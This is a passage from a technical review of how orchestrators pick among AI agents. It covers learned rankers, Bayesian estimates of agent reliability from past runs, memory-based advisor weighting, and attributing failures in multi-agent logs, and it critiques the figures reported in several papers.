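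SARL, which starts from a language model's shortlist, did better. It beat the language model alone on three datasets and tied on GTA, but on MedAgentBench it scored 84.73% against the language model's 99.00%. MedAgentBench has only eight tools, so a language model can easily read every description without a shortlist. Averaged over the five datasets, the language model alone scored 88.5% and SARL 88.1%. Song and Zhao report a rise in average accuracy from 53.3% to 73.4%, but don't say which results went into those averages.

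The gains on MCPToolBench++ and TRAIL are small. Each would amount to about 13 calls even if the test had included every recorded call. The only substantial gain is 9.35 points, on agent-data_protocol. It is unclear what produced this gain, because Song and Zhao describe SARL's second step in one place as a learned scorer and in another as a second pass by the language model with a more detailed prompt.

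The sixth dataset, Who&When, consists of failed runs, so Song and Zhao count a lower match with the record as better. SARL matched it 12.66% of the time, the language model alone 25.31% and embedding search 95.3%. But a low match rate doesn't show that a method chooses well, because picking at random from the dataset's 194 tools would match the record about 0.5% of the time and score best.

### The ceiling that the shortlist sets

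A scorer can't choose an agent that the search left out, so recall is a ceiling on accuracy. With one correct agent per subtask,

Top-1 accuracy = recall × accuracy when the correct agent is on the list

On GUI-360°, a dataset of actions in desktop programs, the scorer seems to have done about as well as the search allowed. The right tool was among the first ten results for 61.7% of calls, and SARL's accuracy was 61.9%, 0.2 points above that ceiling. But the search was poor. Song and Zhao count 19 tools in this dataset, so ten drawn at random would include the right one 53% of the time.

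Song and Zhao's figures for agent-data_protocol contradict each other. They report that the language model's search succeeded 39.92% of the time, which should be the maximum for SARL's accuracy, yet SARL's accuracy was 79.85%. SARL also exceeds the reported maximum on GTA (100% against 97.05%), MCPToolBench++ (77.57% against 66.49%) and Seal-Tools, a dataset with 4,076 tools (99.9% against 98.4%).

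On the moderate-sized datasets, the reported success rates probably don't measure the recall of SARL's shortlists. The shortlists had room for 20 candidates and MedAgentBench has only eight tools, so recall there should be 100%, but the reported figure is 86.43%. The rates reported for embedding search are also almost identical to its Top-1 accuracy on four datasets (66.47% and 66.5% on MCPToolBench++, for example), so they seem to measure how often the first result was correct. The rates for the language model's search may come from the embedding search too, since the two sets of rates never differ by more than 0.11 points. In addition, the language model picked the right tool from the full list 70.5% of the time, so it should not have missed that tool in 60% of its shortlists.

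The same mistake could explain why the scorer seemed to lower accuracy after an embedding search. For Who&When, Song and Zhao write that a retrieval success rate of 4.01% reduces an accuracy of 95.25% to 3.82%, which is the product of the two (their table gives 13.82%). If they calculated the other results this way, but used Top-1 accuracy instead of recall, adding a scorer could only appear to lower accuracy. This is a guess from the numbers. If it is right, SARL's 79.85% is possible after all, but its true ceiling and the scorer's effect after an embedding search are unknown.

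### Copying old choices or learning from outcomes

Song and Zhao's general formula includes the outcome of each call, but the loss they train with uses the old orchestrator's choice of agent as the label. The scorer therefore learns to imitate past choices, whether or not they worked, and Top-1 accuracy measures how often it matches them. Ignoring outcomes matters little when the records are reference solutions that someone has checked, but it matters a great deal when they are logs of ordinary runs.

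A scorer trained to imitate past choices can learn the wrong weights. In the invoice example, suppose the old orchestrator chose A by similarity. The softmax loss raises a feature's weight if the labelled agent's value for that feature is above the candidates' average, and lowers it if the value is below. Weighted by the shares given earlier, the average is 0.785 for similarity and 0.846 for success rate. A's values are 0.82 and 0.60, so training on this choice raises the weight of similarity and lowers the weight of success rate. If C is labelled instead because it read the invoice correctly, both weights move the other way.

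Song and Zhao warn in their impact statement that the method may amplify popularity and "incumbent advantage" in past logs. This bias can also grow over time, since each call to a favoured agent adds another example in that agent's favour.

Wu and colleagues ran about 20 candidates on every query and labelled each by its own result, so the scorer did not learn by imitation. This makes the comparison between candidates fair, but few builders could afford to run 20 agents for each training example.

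A compromise that takes fewer resources is to imitate only successful runs. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) does this for planning problems written in a formal language, where a program can check whether the final plan is valid. The orchestrator picks one of 21 agents at each step, and if the run ends in a valid plan, every choice in it becomes a positive example. This also treats useless steps in successful runs as positive examples, and discards good choices from runs that later went wrong.

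Ordinary logs hold a further trap, because they show only how the chosen agent did. If the old orchestrator sent C only the clean scans, C's record will look better than it should. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, address this problem for the choice among language models, and the same reasoning applies to agents. They begin with a prediction r of how well each candidate would do on the request, then correct it wherever the log contains a real outcome:

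estimate = r + (outcome − r) / p, if the old orchestrator chose this candidate

estimate = r, if it chose another

Here p is the probability that the old orchestrator would choose this candidate for such a request. Suppose C truly succeeds on 90% of invoices of a certain kind, the prediction is 0.8, and the old orchestrator chose C for a quarter of them. A success gives an estimate of 0.8 + 0.2 / 0.25 = 1.6, a failure gives 0.8 − 0.8 / 0.25 = −2.4, and an invoice that went to another agent gives 0.8. No single estimate is sensible except the last, but the average is

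0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × (−2.4)) = 0.9

which is C's true rate. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the average comes out right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

It requires that the old orchestrator gave every candidate some chance. If the old orchestrator never called D, p is zero and the log can't correct a wrong prediction about D. If an orchestrator always calls the agent whose description is most similar to the task, its log has the same gap for every other agent. The log must also include everything that influenced the old choice, such as whether the scan was clean.

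Tsiourvas and colleagues use the estimates to train a chooser that minimises regret, the average difference in value between the best choice and the one it makes. Picking an agent that succeeds 89% of the time over one that succeeds 90% of the time adds little regret, whereas plain imitation counts every mismatch equally. They report that their method beat earlier ones on two public benchmarks and that ignoring the bias in the log made the choices substantially worse.

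### Microsoft's ranker with graded labels

Zhu and Zhou (2025), in *Agentic Meta-Orchestrator for Multi-task Copilots*, describe a learned ranker in two Microsoft production systems. One is a shopping assistant for Microsoft 365, and the other checks proposed code changes for problems with Chinese characters. Their labels come neither from old choices nor from outcomes, but from ratings of how closely each agent's job fits the request. For the prompt "How much is M365 Business Standard annual subscription?", the ratings are:

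| Agent or category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Ask for Price | 2 |
| Microsoft Products | 1 |
| Separator Class | 0 |
| Compare Products | −1 |
| Non-Microsoft Products | −2 |

The Separator Class is an artificial candidate that marks where the list should end. Any agent the ranker puts below it is treated as irrelevant to the request, so the number of selected agents can vary by prompt without a fixed limit.

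The features are embeddings of the prompt and of each agent's description. Training adjusts the prompt's embedding and leaves the descriptions' embeddings fixed. The loss compares each agent with all those that have a lower rating:

P(agent) = exp(its score) / (exp(its score) + sum of exp(score) over lower-rated agents)

Training raises these probabilities, weighting each agent by 2ʳ − 1, where r is its rating, so an agent rated 2 counts three times as much as one rated 1. As printed, the formula gives the separator zero weight and agents with negative ratings a negative weight, so nothing would push the separator above the irrelevant agents. The working system presumably shifts the ratings to start at zero before applying the weights.

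The main practical benefit is that a new agent needs only a description. An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of outputs, and developers must retrain it to add another. Zhu and Zhou trained on 9 of the shopping assistant's 13 classes and 5 of the code checker's 10, then introduced the others one at a time during testing. Their ranker's accuracy stayed stable, while the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, fell quickly. That drop was to be expected, since the classifier had no output for the new classes.

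The comparison with other language models is more informative. For the shopping dataset of about 30,000 labelled prompts, Zhu and Zhou report each system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, relative to a GPT-3.5 Turbo baseline. Their system scored 15.93% above the baseline, and a fine-tuned Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, scored 8.34% above it. GPT-4o scored 13.67% below the baseline, and a set of agents built with AutoGen scored 2.82% below it. Zhu and Zhou don't publish the baseline's score, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. They also trained their ranker on Microsoft's categories, while GPT-4o had to work from the prompt.

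A public dataset of Amazon product reviews allows a clearer comparison, though it tests sorting texts rather than choosing agents. With 6 broad categories, the ranking method was right 96% of the time and ordinary trained classifiers 95%. With 464 narrow categories, the ranking method was right 83% of the time and the classifiers 72%. The method therefore seems most useful when there are many categories with related descriptions.

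None of the ranker's features records whether an agent has succeeded before. Two agents with the same description would have the same embedding and so the same score, even if one failed half the time. The ranker may still be good enough for a company that builds its own agents and gives each a separate job.

### How much history adds

Song and Zhao's results don't show whether a record of past runs improves the ranking. The direct test would be to retrain the scorer without the history feature and compare the results, but their tables include no such comparison. They also state in their conclusion that the method outperforms "history-only baselines", but the tables include no results for such a baseline.

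A test of this kind also needs plenty of data. *RouteRec* (2026) describes a system that chooses among four recommender agents, and reports the results of retraining it without each group of features in turn. The full version put the right item on its list for 21.5% of 500 users, and the best reduced version did so for 22.3%, a difference of four users. Both did worse than plain keyword search with BM25. The paper rightly draws no conclusion from such small differences about which features matter.

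*WorkflowOps* (2026) offers more direct evidence that history can help. The system plans workflows using a matrix that summarises past collaboration between agents, and removing the matrix lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 5.0 percentage points on a mixed set of tasks. Replacing the embedding-based matching of subtasks to agents with keyword matching lowered accuracy more, by 8.5 to 13.0 points. However, the matrix describes how agents have worked together, and the experiment did not test a separate success rate for each agent, which the invoice orchestrator would need to choose between B and C.

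## Estimating an agent's reliability from its past runs

The invoice orchestrator still ranks agent B first because of two successful runs, which are weak evidence. An agent that reads only 70% of invoices correctly will succeed twice in a row about half the time. The same agent has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching or beating agent C's record of 45 successes in 50 runs.

The usual margin of error hides this problem. For a success rate p over n runs, the standard error is

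√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For C this is 0.04. For B it is zero, which would mean that two runs had measured B's reliability exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and found its error bars too narrow. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. One of the replacements they recommend also gives the orchestrator a better estimate to rank by.

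### Adding one success and one failure

The method starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform Beta prior. Each success then makes high rates more plausible and each failure makes low rates more plausible. The average of the resulting distribution is

estimate = (successes + 1) / (runs + 2)

This is the raw success rate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. The two extra runs lower B's estimate a lot but barely change C's. The orchestrator can use the result as a reliability prior, which is an estimate of how likely an agent is to succeed, based on past runs and made before the current call. The scores below again give similarity and reliability equal weight.

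| Agent | Successes / runs | Raw rate | Estimate | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.591 | 0.82 | 0.705 |
| B | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| C | 45 / 50 | 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.76 | 0.822 |
| D | 0 / 0 | none | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.650 |

C now ranks first, and D has a score although it has never run.

The full distribution holds more information than its average. B's true success rate has a 95% chance of lying between 29% and 99%, and C's between 79% and 96%. B still has about a 30% chance of being the better agent. A paper on agent orchestration, also titled *Position* (2026), therefore recommends that the orchestrator carry the whole distribution from task to task, so that it can decide when an agent with an uncertain success rate is worth trying.

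The starting estimate matters most for agents with few runs. A builder whose agents usually succeed may want to start higher than 0.5. A worked example in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) starts at 0.7 and gives that value the weight of two runs. The estimate rises to 0.80 after one success and 0.85 after two, then drops to 0.68 after a third run fails.

With that starting point, C still ranks first for the invoice subtask, but its lead over B shrinks from 0.057 to 0.011. D, which has never run, overtakes A, which has failed eight times. If the builder starts above about 0.75, B returns to first place. Even with the simple correction, the choice between B and C depends on which reasonable starting belief the builder uses, so a builder should check whether the ranking changes under several of them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) builds in this kind of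 check by calculating each agent's reliability under 32 sets of starting assumptions and reporting the lowest and highest estimates.

### Borrowing evidence from related skills

C's past runs may also have involved a different kind of work, such as clean digital invoices instead of scans. A single score for each agent, which researchers call a global score, can't show this difference.

Skill-conditional reliability is a separate estimate for each agent on each kind of task. It matches the evidence to the subtask, but leaves less evidence for each estimate. Fifty runs spread over ten kinds of task give five runs each, which brings back the problem of small samples. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, reduce the problem by letting each skill borrow from related ones:

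estimate for a skill = sum of (coupling × runs × average score) / sum of (coupling × runs)

Both sums run over all the skills in the agent's record. Coupling is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a run on another skill counts, and runs on the target skill itself have a coupling of 1.

Suppose an agent has read two scanned invoices with an average score of 0.5, and 20 scanned receipts with an average of 0.9. With a coupling of 0.1, the 20 receipts count as two runs:

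(2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8 / 4 = 0.70

A coupling of 0 would use only the invoices and give an estimate of 0.5, while a coupling of 1 would count every run equally and give the global score, 0.86.

The formula doesn't include the Beta correction, so an agent whose only record is two successes still scores 1. A builder can add the correction by adding one success and one failure to the pooled totals, which turns 2.8 / 4 into 3.8 / 6, or 0.63. If an agent has no runs on the target skill, the coupling cancels out of the formula and the agent receives its full score from the related skill, which a dishonest provider can exploit.

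### When separate estimates help

Xia and Wang simulated a pool of 12 agents whose true abilities they knew, with four skills in two related groups, and repeated each setting 500 times. They measured routing regret, which is the chosen agent's shortfall in true ability, averaged over the skills.

In one setting, the agents differed greatly and each had run once on each skill. Regret was 0.176 with separate estimates and 0.107 with pooled ones, a reduction of about 40%. Both kinds of estimate were skill-conditional, so the 40% does not measure improvement over a global score.

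Three conditions determine whether pooled estimates are worth the trouble:

- Agents must differ in what they are good at. If they don't, a global score uses all the evidence and picks equally well.
- Evidence for each skill must be sparse. With many runs per skill, separate estimates are already accurate, and pooling adds little.
- Ability in one skill must go with ability in the other. When the simulated skills were unrelated, pooling at a fixed coupling made the choices worse by 0.018.

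Xia and Wang also tried multiplying the coupling between two skills by their measured correlation across agents, ignoring negative correlations, so that unrelated skills would not affect each other's estimates. On honest data, this version never did worse than estimating each skill separately.

Regret fell from 0.160 to 0.109 as the coupling rose to a weak 0.1, and stronger coupling brought little further gain. A plausible reason is that agents with only one or two runs often have identical scores, and even a small contribution from a related skill breaks the tie.

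### What the AppWorld logs show

Xia and Wang then looked for the same benefit in real records, using the published runs of 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, including a phone, a music service and a payment app, and a program checks whether each task was done correctly. Xia and Wang treated the main app in each task as the skill. There were seven apps, so each agent had an average of 24 runs per skill.

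| How the agent is chosen | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task, picked in hindsight | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Different agents did best on the phone, payment and music apps. Choosing by app raised the average score by 0.041, about a fifth of the gap between always using one agent and choosing the best agent in hindsight. All these choices used raw averages, so the table is evidence about keeping separate records for each skill but doesn't test the pooling formula. The agents ran on models from around 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 70B), and agents built on current models may differ from one another more or less than these did.

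A bigger problem is that Xia and Wang picked the best agents and scored them on the same runs. On those runs, the best agent for an app always scores at least as well on it as the best agent overall, so the gain from choosing by app can't be negative. The positive gains in average score and completed tasks are therefore not the good sign that Xia and Wang take them to be.

Luck alone can produce a gain of this size. If 14 equally good agents each succeeded half the time, independently of one another, the luckiest would appear to succeed about 67% of the time over 24 tasks and about 57% over all 168. Choosing an agent for each app would then seem to add roughly 10 points, even though the agents are equally good. Luck separates real agents less than this because they tend to fail on the same hard tasks, but nobody split the logs to find out how much of the 0.041 gain would remain.

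*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured the inflation in a related setting, the choice of how many answers to sample for each problem. Making the choice on one half of the data and scoring it on the other lowered the apparent best result by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another.

The figure of 0.933 is an even less realistic target, because it is calculated by choosing, after the fact, whichever agent happened to do well on each task. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If they answer independently, at least one is right 65% of the time, but an orchestrator that must commit to one model can't do better than 10%.

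Records of single runs are noisy in practice too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran agents on 87 tasks and found that, for one agent, more than a fifth of the variation in recorded scores depended on which run had been saved. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the hindsight score for a pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which recorded answers were used.

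### A screening test for existing logs

The same three averages form a test that Xia and Wang call the Conditional Information Value Test. A builder can run it on old logs without calling any agent. The pool gets a "green" result, meaning that skill-conditional estimates look worthwhile, if it meets three requirements:

1. The hindsight choice beats the best single agent by at least 0.05.
2. Choosing by skill beats the best single agent by at least 0.03.
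3. No one agent is best at every skill.

Otherwise the result is "amber". The thresholds are practical cut-offs, not tests of statistical significance. Xia and Wang applied the test to the main AppWorld set, to three subsets of it grouped by difficulty, and to a separate, harder set of 380 tasks.

| Tasks | Runs per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill | Result |
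|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 | Green |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 | Green |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 | Green |
| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 | Green |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 | Amber |

On the harder set, the hindsight choice was still 0.25 better than a single agent, but choosing by app gained only 0.010. Xia and Wang conclude that the gain depends on the correlation between skills, because switching between agents helps little when the same ones are good at everything.

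The number of runs could also explain the differences in gain. The gain is largest in the three subsets with 9 to 12 runs per skill, smaller with 24, and almost gone with 47.5. Luck in picking the best agent would produce the same pattern, because its effect shrinks as runs accumulate. Noisy averages also lower the measured correlation between skills, so small samples could explain both columns. The table isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. A builder who uses the test should choose the agents on one half of the logs and calculate the gain on the other half.

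### Task types and current models

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, answer 294 questions in three languages. The questions covered seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the individual scores changed between the runs, so Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

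The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and at least one other model was right on another 29. Assigning one fixed model to each task type recovered 21 of those 29, or 72%, compared with about a fifth of the hindsight gain in AppWorld. Part of the difference probably comes from the stricter scoring, which keeps many lucky answers out of the hindsight total. Lee's task types also have less in common than AppWorld's apps. Mathematics and data extraction require different abilities, while sending a payment and making a playlist both mostly require using an app's commands correctly.

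A builder may care more about the savings than the extra correct answers. The table of models that Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly and cost $3.33 per run, while the best single model cost $7.69.

These figures have the same weakness as the AppWorld ones, since Lee chose the models and scored them on the same questions. Each task type also came from a single source, so a model may have been suited to that dataset rather than to the type of task. Lee's models also answered questions directly, without working as agents. Even so, a small table with one row per task type is an easy starting point, and any more complicated method should have to outperform it.

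Categories don't separate easy questions from hard ones of the same type, and more elaborate methods have not solved this problem. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 ways of choosing a model and found that most reached similar accuracy. The methods learned broad patterns of ability but struggled to predict which model would succeed on a particular hard question.

### Replacing categories with similarity

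Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, do without fixed categories. Their system, BaRe-Mem, was designed for a central model that can ask other models, its advisors, for answers. As the central model reads a question, it represents the text internally as a vector, which BaRe-Mem uses to predict how likely each advisor is to be right:

score = (advisor's weights · question) + (shared weights · answer) + constant

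The dot means that the system multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the products. Each advisor has its own weights for the question, so an advisor can score well on chemistry and badly on law. The second term reflects signs of reliability in the answer itself.

The method is Bayesian linear regression. All weights start at zero, with a stated amount of uncertainty. After someone checks an answer, the system compares the predicted score with the outcome, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and corrects the weights:

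new weights = old weights + gain × (outcome − predicted score)

gain = S x / (1 + v), where v = xᵀ S x

Here x combines the advisor's identity, the question and the answer into one list, S is a matrix that records how uncertain the weights still are, and v is the resulting uncertainty about the score. When v is large, the system learns a lot from one result. Each result also shrinks S, so later ones count for less. Finally, the system converts the score into a probability:

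chance of being right = Φ(score / √(1 + v))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into values near 100%.

In a one-number example, let x always be 1, as if every question were the same, and let the starting uncertainty be 1. After one success, the gain is 1/2, the score rises to 0.5 and the estimated chance is 66%. A second success has a gain of 1/3 and raises the chance to 72%. A failure then has a gain of 1/4 and lowers the chance to 59%. The Beta method gives 67%, 75% and 60% for the same three results.

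For identical questions, BaRe-Mem works much like adding one success and one failure to an agent's record. Its advantage is with questions that are similar but not identical, where a result on one changes the estimate for the others in proportion to how closely their internal representations match. The builder therefore doesn't have to define skills or specify how they are coupled.

The probabilities are less trustworthy than the ranking. In the one-number version, an advisor that always succeeds would approach Φ(1), or 84%, and one that always fails would approach 16%. Feng and colleagues saw this in their tests, where advisors that were almost never right kept estimates of around 20%. An orchestrator that needs calibrated probabilities would have to correct these estimates first.

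### Deciding whether to use advice

A ranking of advisors doesn't show whether any of them is worth listening to. BaRe-Mem therefore also estimates how well the central model would do with and without advice. Its expected accuracy with advice is

T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

T is the estimated reliability of the best advisor on this question, and κ is the central model's own chance of being right. ρ is the central model's accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. The system estimates T and κ for each question, and learns ρ and δ from earlier questions by the same kind of regression.

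The model uses the advice if this accuracy is at least κ. When good advice helps and bad advice hurts, the rule becomes a threshold:

use the advice if T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

Suppose ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.2 and the model would be right 70% of the time on its own. The best advisor then has to be at least 50% reliable for its advice to be worth using. If the model would be right 80% of the time on its own, the threshold rises to 67%. If the model does better alone than with good advice, it should never use the advice.

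Feng and colleagues tested the rule by replacing a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of one central model, Qwen3-14B, on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks where the advisors' abilities varied widely.

| Method | No answers replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Model reads all advice | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
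| Model reads all advice, weighted by reliability | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| Full BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

BaRe-Mem weights advice by reducing the central model's attention to less reliable advisors. This weighting produced nearly all the benefit when most advice was sound. It was not enough when all the advice was misleading, and the option to ignore the advice then added almost 14 points. The other five central models showed the same pattern.

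However, the rule doesn't save the computation needed to query the advisors. BaRe-Mem uses the content of their answers to estimate their reliability, so they must answer before the central model decides whether to use those answers.

### Choosing workers by past results

Feng and colleagues also tested BaRe-Mem on choosing which agent should do a subtask before any of them has answered, as an orchestrator must. They used MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with 2,417 tasks and 6,404 subtasks. The dataset supplied the subtasks, so the experiment tests the choice of worker separately from the quality of the plan. A lead agent sent each subtask to one of seven workers and could try the next worker on the list if it rejected the first report.

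BaRe-Mem was compared with two alternatives. One ranked workers by their past successes, regardless of the subtask. In the other, the lead agent chose workers itself, without help from a memory. The charts label this second method "random", but a footnote explains how it worked. It is a more useful baseline than the label implies, because most current frameworks choose workers this way.

The experiments used three ways of deciding whether to accept a report: accept every first report, let the lead agent judge it, or check it against the dataset's correct answer. When reports were checked against the correct answer, BaRe-Mem completed 51.9% to 55.0% of tasks, depending on which of six small models led the team. This was 9.1 to 11.4 percentage points higher than letting the lead agent choose and 1.8 to 4.9 points higher than choosing by past successes.

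Choosing workers from simple records of their past runs beat the lead agent's own choice by at least 4.2 points for all six lead models. Tailoring the estimates to the subtask brought a smaller further gain. The lead models have about 4 to 14 billion parameters, so a stronger orchestrator might choose workers better without help.

Even without retries, when the system accepted every first report, BaRe-Mem completed 1.4 to 6.9 points more subtasks than the ranking by past successes. It was also 13.4 to 17.8 points ahead of the lead agent's own choice on whole tasks. With enough retries the difference disappears because every method eventually tries all seven workers, so a good ranking mainly saves calls.

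Better checking raised the completion rate more than better ranking did. Replacing the lead agent's judgment with the dataset's answer raised BaRe-Mem's completion rate by 11.6 to 14.2 points. Compared with accepting every result, the lead agent's checks added only 1.5 to 3.0 points for five of the models, and with Ministral-8B they reduced completion from 41.6% to 40.8%.

All of these results depend on unusually good feedback. However the system decided whether to accept a report, it then used the dataset's answers to record in memory the true result for every worker it had called, so even the setting without checks had a perfectly accurate record of the past. To learn in the same way, the accounts department would need someone to verify some of the extracted invoices, though perhaps not many. In the advice experiments, accuracy clearly improved with feedback on about 170 questions, fewer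 than 1% of the total.

It is also unclear how strong the simpler ranking was, because Feng and colleagues describe it both as "historical success counts" and as a success rate. If it used total successes, it favoured workers that the lead agent had called often, and a smoothed success rate would have been a stronger baseline. They did not test smoothed rates for each type of question either, so the results don't show whether internal representations work better than a small table of those rates.

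### Forgetting old results

BaRe-Mem gives the same estimates whatever order the results arrive in. A failure from last year counts as much as one from this morning, which is a drawback when providers update their agents. An earlier system from the same laboratory, described by Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, lets old results fade. Its score for an agent on a new question amounts to

sum over past questions of (fading × similarity² × outcome)

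The outcome is again +1 or −1. Similarity measures how close the new question is to the past one, and fading multiplies each result by a fixed factor below 1 every time another question arrives. Σ-Mem also records in a second table which agents tend to be right or wrong together, so that agreement between two agents that tend to make the same mistakes counts for less.

Feng and colleagues tested the score on six benchmarks that differed from the training data, using it to choose one of three models before any had answered. Accuracy was about 60.7%. The best single model, identified in hindsight, reached 57.5%, and using the best model for each part of the benchmarks reached 60.8%. Σ-Mem nearly matched the 60.8% without knowing in advance which model was best at what. But after each question it received feedback on whether each of the three models had been right, whereas an orchestrator normally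 gets only the result of the agent it called.

That difference matters because the score adds up results instead of averaging them. This is harmless if all agents have equally long records. If we ignore fading and similarity in the invoice example, A scores 12 − 8 = 4 and B scores 2. A ranks higher only because it has run more often, even though it failed 40% of the time.

Memory can also reduce accuracy when the record is mixed. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues swapped some of the strongest model's correct answers with wrong answers from a weaker one, then had a central model choose among the answers. When they swapped 90% of the eligible answers, the record clearly favoured a different model, and Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 71.0% to 77.0%. When they swapped half, Σ-Mem lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 66.0%. The record no longer clearly favoured any model, but it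 still led the central model to depart from its own assessment of the answers.

A builder can add forgetting to the Beta method without either system. Before recording a new result, the program multiplies the agent's stored counts of successes and runs by a factor such as 0.98. At 0.98, the record never counts for more than 50 runs, so if an agent gets worse after an update, its estimate falls within a few dozen calls. However, the estimate also never becomes more certain than 50 runs allow.

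## Crediting outcomes and testing agents with little history

The estimates so far depend on knowing each agent's successes and failures. But a log holds timed entries, so someone has to work out which entries belong together, whether the run succeeded, and which agents deserve the credit or blame.

### From log entries to a calling tree

Song and Zhao build calling trees in four steps:

1. A program rewrites every log entry as an event in a standard format, with the time, the caller, the agent or tool it called, the cost and the delay.
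2. It links each event to its parent, the call that triggered it.
3. It arranges the linked events into a tree with the orchestrator at the root.
4. It lists every agent and tool in the run, with details such as whether the call succeeded.

Finding a call's parent is the step most likely to go wrong. Tracing software often gives each call an identifier and stores the caller's identifier beside it, so the program can read the link. Other logs number the callers. If a log has neither, Song and Zhao's program assumes that the previous call in the session was the parent.

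That guess is wrong in ordinary cases. Suppose the invoice orchestrator calls the extraction agent, then the comparison agent, then the letter-writing agent, and keeps control throughout. The true tree has three branches, but the guessed tree is a chain in which the extraction agent called the comparison agent, which called the letter-writing agent. If the system handles two invoices at once, a text-recognition call for one can be placed under the agent that was reading the other. A scorer trained on such trees would learn from agent pairings that never occurred. Song and Zhao don't report how many of their links are guesses.

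Even a correct tree can leave out whose information an agent used, which anyone tracing an error needs to know. The comparison agent uses the extraction agent's output, but neither calls the other, so the tree has no link between them. Recency is a poor guide to whose information an agent used, too. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks for errors at the points where one step uses another's output. On one set of failed runs, replacing the sources a model had picked as relevant with the most recent events lowered the share of findings that fell on the faulty step from 28.4% to 15.0%. Accuracy at naming that step fell from 56.6% to 54.6%.

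### Deciding whether a run succeeded

Program checks are the most dependable labels, but only for what they test. For an invoice, a program can check whether the extracted amounts add up to the printed total. This catches a misread price but not a misread product name.

A language model can judge results that no program can test. Its mistakes do limited harm if they are equally common for all agents. If a judge rejects 10% of correct results and accepts 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 82% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 58% of the time, so the ranking stays correct. But if the judge accepts every correct result and also half of the weaker agent's failures, because that agent writes fluently, the weaker agent appears to succeed 80% of the time.

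User feedback is closest to what the operator cares about, but it is sparse and arrives late. *Position*, the paper on agent orchestration, proposes recording whether the user accepted a result and weighting each reviewer's judgments by how often they matched later outcomes. If a clerk approves an extraction without opening the scan, the system records a success with very little evidence that the extraction was correct. A builder can store the source of each label so that a supplier's later complaint can override the clerk's approval.

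### Which agent's record should suffer

Suppose the extraction agent reads a quantity of 10 as 100. The comparison agent correctly reports that this doesn't match the purchase order, and the letter-writing agent accuses the supplier of overcharging. Counting the failure against all three agents is easy, but it lowers an agent's score for mistakes other agents made. A flawless comparison agent that always worked with an extraction agent as unreliable as A would appear to succeed only 60% of the time.

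Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a stricter rule. An error is decisive if correcting it, and having the later steps follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts, which here is the misread quantity. Under this rule the comparison agent gets no blame, even if it was also supposed to question implausible quantities.

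To test whether language models could apply the rule, Zhang and colleagues assembled Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested GPT-4o with three approaches. It was best at naming the agent when given the whole log at once (53.5% accuracy) and best at finding the step when given the log one step at a time (14.2%). On the shorter runs, GPT-4o found the step less often when given the whole log at once than random guessing would have.

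Results in 2026 are much better. *DeFA* (2026), which has some of the highest published figures, describes a system that maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, traces how possible errors spread through this map, and asks a language model to pick the decisive error. Guo and colleagues' system also examines how each agent used what it received. It separates agents that introduced an error from those that passed one on or repaired one, and it does not need the right answer to the task.

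| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best approach for each column (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Sample from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
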